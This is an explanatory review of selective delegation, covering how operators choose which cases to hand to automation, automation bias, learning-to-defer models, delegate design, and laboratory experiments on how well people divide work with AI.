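# Selective delegation to automated systems and what it means for human oversight

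## What selective delegation is and why hard cases matter

In selective delegation, a person decides, as work arrives, which cases, phases or actions to hand to an automated system and which to keep. It occurs wherever someone, here called the operator, supervises automation and also has the authority to do the job personally.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) reports a simulator trial of selective delegation in air traffic control. Six professional controllers from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, could give a computer full control of any flight. As each aircraft approached, the controller clicked either to take it or to pass it to the computer, and could reverse the choice at any moment. Controllers mostly gave the computer the aircraft that crossed the sector at a constant level. They gave more attention to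 aircraft that had to climb or descend, but often passed these to the computer once they had nearly reached their level and had no conflicts ahead. One controller kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo plane for the whole crossing, even though it stayed at one level, because it was close to lower airspace that Maastricht does not control and might disrupt traffic there.

The flights a controller decides in person are the retained cases. Coverage is the share of all cases that the automation decides. Wholesale acceptance, at one extreme, means letting the automation decide every case or approving whatever it proposes. Approving everything counts because a person can sign off on every item without really deciding any of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how overseers who are asked for verification too often may fall back on approving by habit. Wholesale refusal is the other extreme.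 In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge recalls an automated plant where management had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Many people seem to fall between delegating everything and delegating nothing, though some of the evidence covers only what they say they would do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, AI answers to questions about videos. After each answer, participants said how they would handle a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and check its output 58.7 percent of the time, to reject it 29.1 percent and to delegate fully 12.2 percent. Participants leaned further towards delegation on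 trials where their trust was above their own average, so the same person's choice varied from case to case.

### Who divides the work, and along what lines

An allocation rule is any rule that settles who decides which case. At Maastricht, the controllers made their own rules as they went along. A machine can apply the rule instead. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that outputs a set of possible answers, built to include the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine's answer stands if the set has only one member; otherwise, a person picks from the set.

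An organisation can also decide in advance which work goes to AI and which to people. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, teams classify every item of work during planning and can restrict an item to people. Two reasons for doing so have little to do with the item's difficulty: a mistake would have severe consequences, as in a security audit, or staff need to do some work by hand to stay competent.

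Under these rules, the same person would receive different cases. If the machine refers cases it is uncertain about, the person gets those that are hard for the machine, whereas an organisation worried about liability would send them those where mistakes would be costly. Which cases operators keep when they are free to choose is an empirical question, and the answer is less settled than it might seem.

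The unit of division varies too. The Maastricht trial divided work by whole flight and, in practice, by phase of flight. Bainbridge describes process plants where normal operation and shutdown are automatic and people handle start-up and abnormal conditions. Work with AI agents is often divided by individual action. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator let agents write the code and do much of the technical review, but kept authority over what entered production. Coverage depends on what is counted, so for that project it would be high for code written and zero for release decisions.

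de Rooij and colleagues have a particular reason for preferring whole flights. If a computer proposes solutions for every flight and a controller approves them, the controller may have to repeat most of the analysis to know whether a proposal is any good. Giving each side its own flights avoids that duplication, at least until a human flight and a computer flight get in each other's way.

Operators can also step in at different times. They can keep a case from the start, or let the machine produce a recommendation or decision and then replace it with their own, which is called an override. The two are easy to confuse because both end in a human decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision is made, and a switch if the machine's decision goes through anyway. A switch can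 redirect the process but isn't necessary for it to run. A system that waits for approval has a gate, and one that allows a short time for a veto has a switch, even if their screens look similar.

An operator who retains a case is a gate, because nothing happens until they act. Once they have fully handed a case over, they are at most a switch that can turn the system on or off. This test doesn't perfectly separate keeping a case from overriding the system, though. A judge who must sign an order is a gate, but may also be overriding the system if they read its risk score first and then departed from it.

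Overrides and cases that people keep from the start leave different records for anyone studying the results. An override leaves both the system's answer and the person's. A case kept from the start may leave only the person's answer, unless someone arranges a shadow run, which computes the system's answer without letting it affect the decision.

### Bainbridge's leftover tasks

The worry about hard cases goes back to Bainbridge's paper on process control. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to replace them by automating what they can. The operators are left with the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate", which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job.

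One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, and automating the easy parts of the job can make this harder. By the time an operator steps in, the process is probably behaving strangely, so controlling it takes more skill than usual, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling. Someone who has spent months watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone called in suddenly doesn't have that time.

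Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. And when a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

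The argument is persuasive, but only a handful of studies support it, and there is no count of which cases ended up with people. Bainbridge's operator also did not choose which tasks to keep and is left with whatever was not automated. A Maastricht controller who takes a climbing flight, by contrast, has been working traffic all shift and keeps practising climbs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that automation leaves overseers least prepared for rare events and situations that call for deep familiarity. That seems right for people who only watch, but those who choose to keep the difficult work may be more at risk of losing routine skills.

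Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in 1997. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, which they traced commonly to false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 percent of the healthy cases. It will sound about eleven times per 1,000 cases, and ten of those alarms will be false, so people will stop listening to it even though it is right 99 percent of the time. Abuse, which Bainbridge also criticized under another name, is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product.

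Selective delegation counts as use in this scheme, but it can include both misuse and disuse. An operator might delegate the cases that the machine gets wrong and keep the ones it would have got right, even while coverage looks sensible. This is hard to measure. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, defines misuse as the share of wrong cues that people accepted and disuse as the share of correct cues that they rejected. Both rates exclude cases that the operator withheld from the machine, because those cases have no cue.

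### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong instruction. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, takes this distinction from a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. In radiology and pathology, incorrect AI prompts raise false-positive rates and reverse correct diagnoses, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* discusses automation bias alongside the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human forecast even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate.

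Rules on human oversight focus heavily on the first of these failures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as *Beyond Automation* summarises it, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, including by staying alert to automation bias and being able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Sceptics of such rules focus on the same failure. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts Green's argument that oversight policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. It also describes the best-studied remedy, which is to make people commit to a decision before they see the machine's. This reduces overreliance, but people like it less than designs that don't reduce it.

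All of this assumes that a person is looking at a system's output. An operator who withholds a case from the machine has no output to defer to. Even an alert, well-trained operator without automation bias can leave the machine untested on a whole class of cases.

### What "hard" can mean

"Operators keep the hardest cases" can mean at least four things, because a case can be hard for the person, hard for the machine, high in stakes or difficult to check.

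A case can be hard for the person, meaning that people make many errors on it or find it a lot of work. There is decent reason to doubt that operators keep such cases for themselves. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Over 68 trials, the aviators switched it on unprompted in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, the tasks that need continual attention. They did so in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. Their stated trust in automation did not predict these choices.

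But the sample was small and the task was artificial. Ranes and colleagues also report earlier findings that heavy demands lead some people to engage automation to save effort and others to disengage it because they feel exposed. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko of the second pattern, in which the men let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

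A case that is difficult for the machine can be easy for a person. The Maastricht computer could not clear an aircraft to fly direct to a later point on its route, so controllers took flights over, often for less than a minute, gave that one instruction and handed them back. This is among the easiest tasks in a controller's job. A case can also be hard for both the person and the machine and still be better left to the machine. For example, a person might err 30 times in 100 on one case and the machine 20, while on another the person errs 3 times in 100 and the machine 15. The first case is harder for both, but if the aim is fewer errors, the person should keep only the second. Formal models develop this point.

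Stakes are also separate from difficulty, since an easy decision can be disastrous to get wrong. Some of the restricted items in *HAIF* are high-stakes, and Bainbridge noted that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component, however efficient they were. Chiatti and colleagues suggest that a user may trust an AI system and still not fully delegate a task that feels risky or personally meaningful.

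That leaves cases where nobody can readily tell whether the output is right. Chiatti and colleagues also point out that people who lack expertise find it harder to do the work themselves, and so may delegate even to a system they trust less. They then hand over work they cannot check, though a careful operator might be expected to keep it.

Real cases mix these senses. The Beluga was easy by its number of level changes, but awkward because of where it was and what might happen nearby. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that a flight's perceived complexity depends more on its interactions with surrounding traffic than on the number of actions it needs, and that this complexity changes during the flight.

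### What the evidence has to answer

A log of operators' choices records which cases they keep, but testing whether those cases are harder requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the choices themselves. Otherwise, operators would appear to keep complex cases only because every case they kept was counted as complex.

Testing whether operators decide the retained cases better than the machine would requires the operator's and the machine's answers on the same cases, and some way of knowing which was right. The operators' results alone prove little, whether good or poor, because the machine might have done better or worse.

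A coverage gap is a class of cases that the automation seldom decides, so its performance there is unknown, however good its record elsewhere. Outcome data can also mislead because of selective labels, which are outcomes that exist only for cases someone chose to treat in a certain way. A shadow run can show how the automation would have decided the cases it was not given. An audit sample, a random draw of cases for full human review regardless of the automation's or the operator's assessment, can check cases that neither had marked as doubtful. Without measures like these, an organisation that wants to delegate more cases has to extrapolate from those its operators were willing to delegate.

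## Formal models of which cases to hand over

Suppose an operator has to divide a day's cases with a machine. For each case *x*, let M(*x*) be the expected loss if the machine decides, counting any errors that survive a check, and let V(*x*) be the cost of that check. Let H(*x*) be the expected loss if the operator decides, and T(*x*) the cost of the operator's time. Expected loss here means the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. The operator should hand over the case when

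M(*x*) + V(*x*) < H(*x*) + T(*x*).

This follows because each case adds either the left side or the right side to the day's total cost, depending on who decides it. If the choice on one case doesn't change the costs of the others, the total is lowest when each case goes to whoever would decide it at lower cost. Much of the research below is about what happens when that condition fails.

The rule compares the operator with the machine, so knowing how hard a case is for only one of them doesn't determine who should handle it. Suppose there are 100 cases each of types A and B. The operator errs on 30 percent of type A cases and the machine on 5 percent. For type B, the operator errs on 5 percent and the machine on 20 percent. This example leaves out the time and checking required and assumes that every error does the same harm.

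| What the operator keeps | Errors on A | Errors on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Neither type | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Only A, the type hardest for the operator | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Only B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the operator keeps the cases they find hardest, this team performs five times worse than it could, and worse than either the operator or the automated system would alone.

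Having the person keep whatever is hard for the machine happens to give the right answer here, but it gives the wrong one for the earlier pair of case types, where the error rates were 30 and 3 percent for the person and 20 and 15 percent for the machine. With 100 cases of each type, giving the person the type that is harder for the machine produces 45 errors, while the reverse produces 23.

The stakes and the time a decision takes can also change whether to hand a case over. On type B, the operator makes 15 fewer errors per 100 cases than the machine. If an error takes 20 minutes to fix, keeping a B case saves three minutes of rework on average, which isn't worthwhile if the decision takes the operator five. If an error takes 200 minutes to fix, keeping the case saves 30. On type A, however, higher stakes strengthen the argument for the machine.

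### What checking and time cost

The rule treats the effort of checking as fixed, although operators usually choose how hard to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both the probability of delegating a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task whenever they catch an error.

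At any level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with how much they delegate. So the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and workers end up doing the work manually, delegating with checks or delegating without checks.

The values that Huang and colleagues use for their plots show how a sensible worker can delegate too much even when neither the worker nor the institution is biased or wrong about the AI. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. Delegating without checks therefore loses the worker 1.4 units on average, which is worthwhile if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the institution, which gives the worker's effort only 30 percent weight. The institution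 therefore loses 2.6 units on average, and the saved effort offsets at most 1.5 of them.

Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in behaviour. With the same values and a manual-work cost of 1 unit, workers whose checking skill is just below about 0.35 on the model's scale do everything by hand, while those just above it hand everything over and check with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. The main model gives every task the same difficulty, so it is more informative about which workers delegate than about which cases they keep, but Huang and colleagues find that the broad pattern holds when difficulty varies.

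*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about incentives. In its model, the firm wants at least as much human effort per project as workers choose to give, even when workers judge the AI's ability correctly.

Operators also divide their time between cases, so T(*x*) depends on how busy they are. In *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra unit of review time removes a constant fraction of the remaining avoidable risk, and review is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a minute of review removes about a tenth of the risk, an error does as much harm as losing 200 minutes of the operator's time, and there is no queue. Review is then worthwhile if the risk of error exceeds roughly 5 percent. If a queue builds up and doubles the value of each minute, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and drafts with risks between 5 and 10 percent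 no longer get reviewed.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, study a longer chain in which AI workers produce drafts, an AI judge can screen them, and people approve whatever goes out. Screening helps when reviewers are scarce because it spares them bad drafts. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, screening can slow the system down because the judge sends some good drafts back for rework. The priority order of task types for screening can reverse between these two situations, even if error rates stay the same. A list of cases that people should always keep would therefore need revising whenever the bottleneck moved.

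### Letting the machine decline cases

In selective prediction, a machine scores its confidence in each answer and gives no answer when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the machine decides, and usually also lowers selective risk, the error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and a smaller area under it is better.

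A machine's overall accuracy limits how good this curve can be. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. An ideal system with 90 percent accuracy could decide 900 of 1,000 cases without an error. If it had to decide 950, it would make 50 errors, a selective risk of about 5.3 percent.

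The idea goes back to work by Chow in the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern image classifiers by letting the user set an acceptable level of risk. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, their system classified almost 60 percent of the images. For those images, they could guarantee with 99.9 percent probability that the right label would be missing from the system's top five guesses no more than 2 percent of the time.

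Two systems with similar accuracy can have very different curves. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single classifier with the average of two classifiers on 917 images of cervical cells. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but the single classifier could classify only its most confident 18.3 percent of images without an error, while the averaged pair could classify 72.8 percent.

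That difference is large, but a clinic should be careful about relying on it. Finding the exact point where errors begin requires the right answers, which a clinic doesn't have when it sets its threshold. Also, about three-quarters of the images showed abnormal cells, whereas nearly all slides in a real screening programme are negative. If the machine had to decide every image, the pair would miss 14 abnormal cells and the single classifier would miss 10.

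The pair's stated confidence was also less accurate, even though the pair ranked its answers better. A system whose stated confidence is 99 percent when it should be 90 is badly calibrated, but its ranking may be perfect. Rabanser and Papernot show why correcting the numbers tends not to help much. If the correction keeps the cases in the same order, the machine will decline the same ones at any given coverage. Better ranking requires new information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Even then, some cases can't be predicted from the data, the classifier may be too simple, the test sample may be small, and the cases may change after deployment.

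Selective prediction also does not account for the error rate of the person who receives the declined cases. In the example with 45 and 23 errors, a machine that accurately ranked cases by its own chance of error would decline the first type, on which it errs 20 percent of the time, and pass those cases to someone who errs on 30 percent of them.

### Training the machine around the person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced a method called learning to defer to deal with this problem. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A selective classifier would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

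Madras and colleagues train the model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. They prove that older methods, which apply a fixed penalty for every case passed on, are a special case of theirs in which the person does equally well on every case. Their experiments used partly artificial data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

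Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when all errors do equal harm. The machine should hand a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. This is the basic rule without the terms for time and checking, and they show that a penalty for asking the expert is easy to add.

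Training a classifier together with the rule for passing cases to an expert can work better than training the most accurate classifier possible, estimating the expert's accuracy separately and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients. The larger group is too complicated for a simple classifier, but the expert gets every case in it right. The smaller group is easy to classify with a straight line. A simple classifier trained on all the patients ends up as a compromise between the groups and may do badly on both. If it is trained together with the rule, it can classify the smaller group correctly and leave the larger one to the expert.

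Their training method treats "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the machine for choosing the true label on every example, and also for choosing "ask the expert" on examples where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each label's score is proportional to the chance that the label is correct, and the score for "ask the expert" is proportional to the chance that the expert is correct. If the best label has a 70 percent chance of being right and the expert has a 90 percent chance, the scores are about 0.37 and 0.47, so the machine hands the case to the expert.

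Recent work has extended this approach to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) derives a family of training losses for that setting, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a known fee for consulting each expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each label separately from the probability that each expert is right, then compares them, instead of treating experts as extra answers.

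These papers prove that as training approaches its ideal result, the division of cases approaches the best one possible. That is useful for assessing a training method, but it can't be used to predict how a hospital's own doctors will perform next year. The standard set-up treats experts as fixed, an assumption researchers have started to relax, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Others no longer assign each case to either the person or the system. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the person makes every decision and the system chooses only what information to show them.

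In every version with an either-or choice, the machine or its designer decides who handles each case. Under selective delegation, the operator decides, so the designer can only build the machine and observe which cases people hand over.

### Designing a delegate for someone who sees only categories

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. The delegate is a machine that acts without review. Each case has a set of features, and the operator and the machine each see only some of them. With a shopping agent, for example, the user knows how urgently they need an item, and the agent knows how the item's price compares with the market.

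Cases that look the same to the operator form a category. The operator must treat all the cases in a category alike, either handing them all over to the machine or taking the same action in each. The machine chooses an action for each case it receives, using its own set of observed features. The operator hands over a category if the machine's average loss there is lower than their own. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the correct one, so a large mistake counts for much more than several small ones.

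In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, the operator can distinguish four equally common categories, and the machine can distinguish four signals of its own. In category 3, the correct action is always 40, so the operator is always right. In the other categories, it is 40 under one of the machine's signals and either 0 or 8 under the rest. The operator can't see the signals, so their best choice in those categories is always the average, 12.

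The machine receives signals about each case but not its category. If it has to handle every case, it should choose the average correct action for each signal, and category 3 raises those averages. But the operator will never hand over category 3 cases, so a designer who knows this can exclude category 3 and average over the other three.

| Category | Operator's loss | Best standalone machine's loss | Best delegate's loss |
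|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| 4 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average when deciding everything | 204 | 202 | 268 |
| Average when the operator keeps category 3 | – | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The best delegate performs worse alone than the best standalone machine, but about ten times better as part of the team. Choosing by a benchmark that tested each machine on every case would therefore lead to the wrong machine for the team. The operator also keeps the category that is easiest for them and hardest for the machine, so "operators keep the hardest cases" would be true only if "hardest" meant hardest for the machine.

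The benefit of designing a machine for the team, rather than to work alone, has no upper limit. Suppose there are two categories and two signals, with correct actions of 0 and 1 in the first category and 0 and 100 in the second. The best standalone machine compromises between 1 and 100 under the second signal, and the team's average loss with it is about 613. A machine designed only for the second category makes no errors there, and the operator loses little by handling the first, so the average loss falls to 0.125. Replacing 100 with larger numbers widens the gap without limit.

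A model of how people rely on AI provides some support for this. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) simulates people deciding whether to defer to an AI on images. Teams made better decisions with an ensemble of specialist models than with the standard AI, even though each specialist was less accurate individually.

Greenwood and colleagues also consider a company that wants people to use its machine as much as possible. To get the operator to hand over a category they would otherwise keep, the company may have to make the machine perform worse on other categories, and the resulting team can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a machine is a good delegate.

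### Why the best delegate is hard to find

With fixed error rates, as in the A/B example, the designer can decide separately whether to hand over each type of case. Here, the machine's best action for a given signal depends on which categories it will receive, so adding one category can change its performance on all the others, and the designer has to choose the whole set at once. If the operator sees ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 categories and 2 to the power of 1,024 possible sets, far too many to try one by one.

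Cleverer methods can't avoid this in general. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible cases. The proof shows that such an algorithm could also be used to find the largest group of mutually connected points in certain networks, a problem already known to be hard.

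The problem is much easier when the correct action is the sum of two parts, one depending on features the operator can see and the other on features the machine can see, and the two sets of features vary independently. The designer can then sort the categories by the operator's part and consider only runs of consecutive categories, because the best set of any given size will be one of these runs. The problem is also manageable if either side has only a few features that the other lacks.

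Companies are unlikely to solve this problem directly. It is more natural to release a machine, see what people use it for, improve it for those uses and repeat. Retraining on usage data would have much the same effect, even if nobody planned it. Each round leaves the team at least as well off, so the process eventually settles on a design, though perhaps one that small changes can't improve but a different design would beat.

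In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, operators use the first machine in only one of four categories. After two redesigns, the process settles on a machine that handles two categories. The best machine would have handled only one category, outside those two, and taken nearly the opposite actions from the redesigned machine.

They also simulated the process for problems in which the correct action is a weighted sum of the features, with random weights. They varied the number of features available to the operator and to the machine from one to six and drew 1,000 problems for each combination. Repeated redesign found the best delegate in 26 percent of problems when the operator had six features and the machine had one, and in 86 percent when the operator had one and the machine had six. The success rate rose with the number of machine features and fell with the number of operator features,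 because more operator features allow more possible sets of categories.

Failing to find the best delegate often did little harm. In separate simulations where both sides saw the same number of features, the loss approached the lowest possible as that number grew. This is fairly encouraging for ordinary product development, although weighted sums are among the easy cases, and using a worse delegate may do more harm in real tasks.

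Redesign can also widen a coverage gap while every figure the company tracks is improving. In the four-category example, the machine's loss in category 3 rises from 590 to 1,049 once the designer disregards that category. Nobody notices, because the operator never hands over category 3 and the increase doesn't affect the team's results. But if the operator is away one day and the machine has to cover everything, it will be much worse at category 3 than the original machine would have been.

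### When the person's effort depends on the machine

Most of these models treat the operator's skill as fixed, but *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 model of adaptive delegation, lets it vary. A central coordinator assigns each task to the AI, to a person or to a person who reviews the AI's work. The person prefers to exert less effort and adjusts that effort to the AI's accuracy. The coordinator therefore can't divide the tasks based only on how well people review now, because their reviewing will change if the AI does. The model's solution is an equilibrium, a division of tasks and a level of effort at which neither the coordinator nor the person would gain by changing their own choice.

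A simple example, separate from that paper, shows how more errors can get through when the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching an error equals their effort, and each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. The reviewer will then work harder when errors are more common. Suppose also that their best level of effort is four times the AI's error rate. If the AI errs on 20 percent of cases, the reviewer catches 80 percent of its errors, and 4 errors per 100 cases get through. If the AI errs on only 10 percent, the reviewer catches 40 percent of its errors, and 6 get through. At an error rate of 5 percent, the number falls back to 4.

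Each improvement in the AI benefits the reviewer by saving effort, but the first leaves an organisation that cares only about errors worse off. An allocation rule based on how carefully people reviewed last year's AI could be wrong for a new one, even if the new one is more accurate. Contracting models cover how the organisation might pay people to stay vigilant.

In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident, which avoids paying people for reviews they would put little effort into.

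The division of work can also affect how much people and the AI improve. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a review as something that can correct the case at hand, give the reviewer practice and provide feedback that improves the AI. The review that helps most now may not be the one that most improves decisions on later cases, so an organisation might want an operator to keep some cases that the basic rule would hand over.

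### Who knows the error rates

All of these rules require estimates of how the machine would perform on cases the operator keeps and how the operator would perform on cases they hand over. The models mostly assume these estimates are available. Huang and colleagues fix the success rates of the worker and the AI in advance. A risk-coverage curve requires the correct answers for both declined and accepted cases. Mozannar and Sontag need examples that include both the expert's decision and the true label, which makes their method vulnerable to the selective labels problem.

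Greenwood and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator knows, for each category, whether they or the machine will do better. They suggest that people might learn this by delegating, or from other users who have delegated. That seems plausible for categories people often hand over, but is much less plausible for a category nobody delegates. People's impressions of the machine may also be out of date after it has been redesigned a few times.

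An operator who keeps type A and hands over type B can see from their records that they err on 30 percent of their cases and the machine errs on 20 percent of its own. They might conclude that their cases are harder, or that the machine is slightly better overall. But they cannot tell from these figures that swapping the two types would cut total errors from 50 to 10. For that they would need the machine's error rate on A and their own on B, which they don't have because the machine handles no A cases and they handle no B cases. Whether people follow the basic rule when they have this information is a question for experiments.

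*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) presents a method for when the AI's reliability on each task is unknown at the start. People label some of the same items as the AI, and each label improves the current estimate and helps decide where the next label should go. Compared with spreading labels evenly, this method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer human labels for the same accuracy in synthetic tests, and 4.5 percent fewer in a survey with 68 tasks. The modest saving in the survey suggests that an even spread may be a decent place to start.

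For types A and B, a small sample would be enough. A shadow run on 40 random A cases would probably show about two errors by the machine, compared with 12 by the operator. But someone has to determine the right answers, and rare categories take much longer to test. It takes about 60 correct decisions in a row to be 95 percent confident that a machine errs on fewer than 5 percent of cases in a category. Collecting that many would take 12 years if the category comes up five times a year.

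## Laboratory experiments on what people delegate

The most direct test of whether people divide work well with a machine is to tell them how accurate it is and let them decide case by case whether to delegate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) did this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had to pick the right label for each photograph from a list of ten. Every label came with 13 example pictures, so nobody needed to know in advance what a particular breed of dog looked like. The machine, an image classifier called Inception v3, labelled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

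One group of 149 people worked alone. Another 154 had an extra button that passed the photograph to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was overall but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for every correct label, whether they or the AI chose it.

To find out what would happen if the AI did the delegating, the researchers had another 146 people label all 100 photographs, then simulated pairing each person with the AI. The AI's label counted if its confidence was at least 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's label counted.

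| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people who couldn't, and they did worse than the AI alone. The average participant would have earned more by delegating all 100 photographs. When the AI did the delegating, the team's accuracy fell below 77 percent with only three of the 146 partners, so the AI benefited even from partners who were less accurate than it was. The results for delegation by the AI were calculated, though, and people might behave differently if they received only the photographs that the AI found difficult.

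Fügener and colleagues also used the people who worked alone to measure difficulty independently of anyone's choice to delegate. They compared the share of this group who labelled each photograph correctly with the share of the other group who passed it to the AI. On the 59 easier photographs, people delegated more as difficulty rose, from about 2 percent of the time for photographs that everyone working alone labelled correctly to about 18 percent for those that 70 percent did. This pattern disappeared on the 41 harder photographs. People delegated about 17 percent of the time when only one in five of those working alone labelled the photograph correctly, and about 19 percent when three in five did.

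These people kept most of the hardest photographs, but only because they kept most of the photographs overall. The photographs they delegated were somewhat harder than the ones they kept. Among the hard photographs, their choices of which to delegate were close to random.

### Dislike of the machine or poor self-knowledge

People might delegate badly because they dislike using AI, because they haven't thought of a good rule or because they can't tell which cases they are getting wrong. Fügener and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 453 new participants, who rated how certain they were about each photograph on a scale from 1 to 4. Some participants delegated as they liked. The researchers advised others to label a photograph themselves if they rated their certainty 4 and to delegate it otherwise. For the rest, the computer applied this rule to their ratings.

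| | Share delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice on when to delegate | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Participants who received the advice delegated about as much as those who had no choice. People who disliked the AI would presumably have ignored the advice, so dislike probably doesn't explain much of the problem. The lack of a good rule didn't explain much of it either, because following one only raised people's performance to roughly that of the AI alone.

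That leaves self-knowledge, which the researchers call metaknowledge. Participants had some. When they chose freely, they were right on 43 percent of the photographs they kept with a certainty of 1 and 87 percent of those they kept with a certainty of 4. But their ratings were much less useful on hard photographs. Average certainty was about 2.8 for a photograph that one person in five could label and 2.9 for one that three in five could, so participants could hardly have separated the two using a rule based on certainty.

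This is a convincing explanation of why good advice didn't help more, but a less convincing full account of what people do when left alone. When people could choose freely, they were right on only 68 percent of the photographs they kept with a certainty of 3, although they knew that the AI's average accuracy was higher. Participants under automatic delegation tended to report higher certainty, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have exaggerated it to keep the photograph. Some people may have liked doing the work themselves, even if they had nothing against the AI.

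The AI also had the advantage of a confidence score for every photograph, while people had only a rough feeling about their own answer and one overall figure for the AI. Even someone with perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have known whether the AI could label the particular photograph they found confusing.

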